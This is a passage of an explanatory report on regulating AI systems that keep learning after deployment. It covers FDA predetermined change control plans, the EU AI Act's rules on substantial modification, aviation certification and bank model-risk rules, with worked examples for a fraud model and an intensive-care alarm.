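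Operators who roll back a system also have to pause its updates, or it will probably learn the same fault again from the same data. They need to know which change to undo. *SafeEvolve* (2026) makes this easier by changing one component of an agent at a time, testing the old and new versions on the same tasks, and saving what it needs to reverse each change. Operators also need a copy from before the fault began. A bank that keeps daily copies of its model for only a week can't reverse a decline in performance that started last month. Restoring the software also doesn't recall an email the system has sent, or compensate a customer who missed a flight because the system blocked their payment.

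### What the limits cost

Say the bank requires one day of shadow running, three days at 1% of traffic to collect 30,000 payments, and then two weeks for labels. Each update then takes 18 days to reach most customers. The model may still learn every hour in the background, but in practice the bank updates its live model every two or three weeks. It could start a new trial and release a version every day, but each version would still have learned from data at least 18 days old, so an update that learned from a week-long fraud attack would reach most customers after the attack had ended.

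Removing the limits brings back the risks they were meant to control. In 2019, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* favored periodic updates after a full evaluation over continuous ones, which might drift. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest a compromise in which experts review a medical model thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic rule approves changes in between. Their strict rule can't keep errors low indefinitely without becoming very slow to approve good updates, so the compromise would rely on the human reviews to control errors over the long term.

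Another compromise is to let only a small part of the system change quickly. The bank could update its estimate of each shop's typical order after every payment, within 20% of the approved value, while its main fraud model still goes through the full 18-day process. Before allowing this, staff could set every estimate to its highest and lowest permitted values and replay past payments to see how much fraud the bank would miss. Premise 6 is much easier to satisfy for these estimates because the bank can limit the damage from a bad update without noticing it first.

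## What regulators allow to change after approval

A bank can decide for itself how far its estimates may move, but the maker of a medical device usually needs a regulator's permission to sell it. The regulator bases that decision on tests of a particular version, so if the device then changes itself, hospitals are no longer using the version that was tested. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer therefore generally has to apply again before making a significant change.

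The FDA can approve some changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The agency proposed this in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 with the same title and three main parts. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers don't have to submit a plan.

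### What goes into a plan

A plan starts with a list of the intended changes. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and making each change specific enough to test. A manufacturer might propose retraining a model on more data of the same kind, making it work with another brand of scanner, or improving it for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data.

The manufacturer then explains how it will make and test each change, including how it will collect and label new data, what will trigger retraining, which results the new version must achieve and how it will tell users about the update. If a version misses its targets, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. It can repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The records of failed tests matter because a manufacturer who looked hard enough for such causes could get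 extra chances to pass.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one. This protects against bio-creep better than either comparison alone, but a device can still gradually lose its improvements. Suppose a device improves from 80% accuracy to 90%, and the plan allows a loss of up to two points in either comparison. A series of one-point losses could then take it down to 78% before it failed the comparison with the original.

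The plan ends with an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all.

### Which changes need a new application

A planned change has to keep the device within its intended use, and should generally also keep it within the approved description of which patients and conditions it is for. The FDA gives hypothetical examples of changes that stay within these limits and changes that don't.

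| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Using heat-sensing cameras, or giving results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain hospitals | The same retraining, but with a different way of determining the right answers |
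| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Also detecting collapsed lungs |
| Imaging system sold with a drug that highlights tumours | Finding lesions faster with no unacceptable loss of accuracy | Using a different dose of the drug |

A change has to be both listed in the plan and tested as the plan describes. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer improved the device for the patients named in its plan but couldn't follow the testing method it had promised. If a manufacturer sells a device that departs from its plan, the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order.

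### An alarm for intensive care

Another of the FDA's examples is software that reads heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires the retrained model to have a significantly lower false-alarm rate and a sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's.

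The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new version detects more than 87%. If the new version is exactly as sensitive as the original, the manufacturer needs about 800 unstable patients in its test data to have an 80% chance of passing. This calculation assumes a one-sided test with a 2.5% risk of error and treats the original 90% as exact. If one patient in 20 becomes unstable, the manufacturer has to collect data on about 16,000 patients.

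In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model passes, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases the new version without another application. In the second, retraining leaves sensitivity and the false-alarm rate unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. Advertising this ability requires a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions. Early warnings might help patients more than the planned reduction in false alarms would, but the FDA has not yet agreed how the manufacturer should prove that they work.

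### Devices that update themselves

The FDA's advice also covers software that changes its own model automatically, which the agency calls continuous learning. Manufacturers should state whether a person or a program will make each change, how often changes will happen, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or adapt separately, for example to each hospital. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but that they add complexity, and it suggests limiting how far the updates can go.

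Officials repeated this at a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), and strongly encouraged manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying. They added that the advice also covers generative AI, although it contains no recommendations specific to that technology.

Continuous learning is hard to combine with the tests in a plan. If the intensive-care alarm updated itself every week, the manufacturer would have to test it on another 16,000 patients each time or reuse old test data, which gradually makes the results less reliable. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this but leaves the method to them.

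Boundaries are more practical if the device adjusts only one number. Suppose a model gives each patient a risk score, and the program can set the alarm threshold anywhere from 20% to 40%. On any given set of patients, sensitivity is lowest at 40% and false alarms are most common at 20%, so the manufacturer can find the worst case for each measure by testing only those two settings. This method does not work for a neural network that adjusts millions of weights, because the worst combination could be anywhere within the permitted range.

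### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

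In 72% of cases, public documents mentioned all four elements the team looked for: the list of changes, the testing method, the assessment of the changes' effects and a plan for notifying users. The remaining manufacturers may have given the FDA details that they did not publish, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one of their devices can't check whether they did.

When the FDA first issued its final guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were locked. The count of 43 plans doesn't separate automatic updates from those that people make, so it can't show whether this has changed. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, the FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, and none of them used generative AI.

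The FDA may soon extend its guidance on change plans to all medical devices, with or without AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists the final version of this broader guidance among the agency's priorities for 2026.

### Planned learning under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach but applies it to many more kinds of system. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

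Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

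Suppose a lender documents that its credit model will adjust its weights every night, within stated limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. Changes within those limits don't require a new assessment, but using the model to screen job applicants does, because that changes its purpose. Some cases are less clear, such as when the model stays within its accuracy limits but starts to rely on different inputs. Official guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026, when the Brussels think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*.

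The FDA reviews the plan for changes before a device goes on sale, but under the EU's AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses, including lending. A lender could therefore set generous limits on its model's learning and approve them itself, although authorities can inspect the documentation later. Medical devices that already need an outside assessment in the EU still need one.

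Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This may not cover every harmful loop. In the hospital whose alerts prevented the outcomes they predicted, the model's first estimate of 40% was correct, and the bias appeared only after retraining. The duty also applies only to systems that keep learning, although human-led retraining can create the same loop.

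These high-risk rules cover the bank's lending model but would not apply to its fraud model, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

None of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the requirements for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and lending, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The requirements for AI in medical devices and some other regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

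According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already in use before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. This gives companies a reason not to redesign old systems. A lender that launched a credit model in November 2027 could keep it outside the rules by not redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it more accurate. If the model learns by itself, the lender could argue that the learning was part of the original design and so doesn't count as a design change. The Act gives no simple test for when a long series of such changes amounts to a new design.

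### Aircraft and banks

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which finished its training before use, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. It treats them separately because engineers can test a learned system before it flies, while a learning system needs continuing checks.

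The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that are frozen at the time of approval and excludes those that learn in operation. Manufacturers can still use flight data to train a new version, but that version needs approval before it flies.

Aviation regulators certify a design, and every aircraft of that type has to match it. If the software on each of 100 aircraft updated itself from that aircraft's own flights, the airline would soon be operating 100 different versions, and an investigation into a fault in one might reveal little about the others. The FDA is willing to consider medical devices that adapt to each hospital, but hospital staff can usually switch off a faulty alarm and watch the patient instead, while a pilot may have only seconds to take over from a faulty control system.

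The AI Act largely leaves aircraft to aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that the 2026 amendments also changed the EU's civil aviation regulation, which determines how AI in aircraft is regulated.

Banks can change most of their models much more freely, because no regulator has to approve a fraud detector before a bank uses it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set the standard approach for American banks in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They told banks to have people independent of the developers validate each model, to monitor it in use and to review it at least once a year. Banks also had to validate material changes, but they largely decided for themselves which changes were material.

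That works well enough when people make the changes, because someone can ask for a validation. When a model recalibrates itself every night, nobody has an occasion to ask unless the bank has set a limit in advance. In 2021, five American financial regulators asked for public comment on AI that updates itself, which they called dynamic updating. They said these updates can range from minor adjustments to entirely new elements in a model and are difficult to review and validate.

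The rules are stricter for models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need, because a model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold less capital. EU banks need their supervisor's permission before they materially change a credit-risk model of this kind. Under a 2014 regulation, one way a change could count as material was by reducing the bank's total risk-weighted credit exposure by at least 1.5%. The regulation also prohibited banks from splitting a material change into several smaller ones.

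That prohibition targets people who might try to avoid review, but a self-updating model could exceed the 1.5% limit through small nightly updates without anyone intending it. The bank would have to measure the total change since the last approved version, as it would for its estimates of typical orders.

### Too slow or too permissive

Dabek and colleagues suggest that the low number of plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. If a device benefits from retraining every three months but each review takes five months, patients will always be using a version that is behind the latest one. A plan removes that delay only for changes the manufacturer anticipated, and adding a plan to a device already on the market usually requires a new application.

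But 5.4% is weak evidence that regulation is holding back useful updates. Some manufacturers may have no better version to release, or may lack the labelled data to prove that a new version is better. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. They concluded that the barriers remain unidentified. Asking manufacturers which updates they abandoned, and why, would help to distinguish the effect of regulation from the difficulty of collecting evidence.

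The opposite objection is that a plan lets a device change a great deal without further review from outside the company. The manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. If the manufacturer later applies to make a different change, the FDA asks for a summary of the changes already made under the plan but doesn't intend to review them again.

A new version can also pass every test and still give many patients different results. Suppose the intensive-care alarm misses 10 of every 100 unstable patients before an update and 10 different ones after it. Its sensitivity is still 90%, but 20 of the 100 patients get a different result. The newly missed patients might mostly share one uncommon condition.

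In its advice, the FDA asks manufacturers two questions that could reveal such a change. The first is which high-risk groups they will test separately. The second is whether they will run earlier patients' data through the new version and report any differences that matter for those patients' care. A regulator could require this comparison for every update under a plan. It needs no new patients, and doctors could examine the cases in which the old and new versions give different results.
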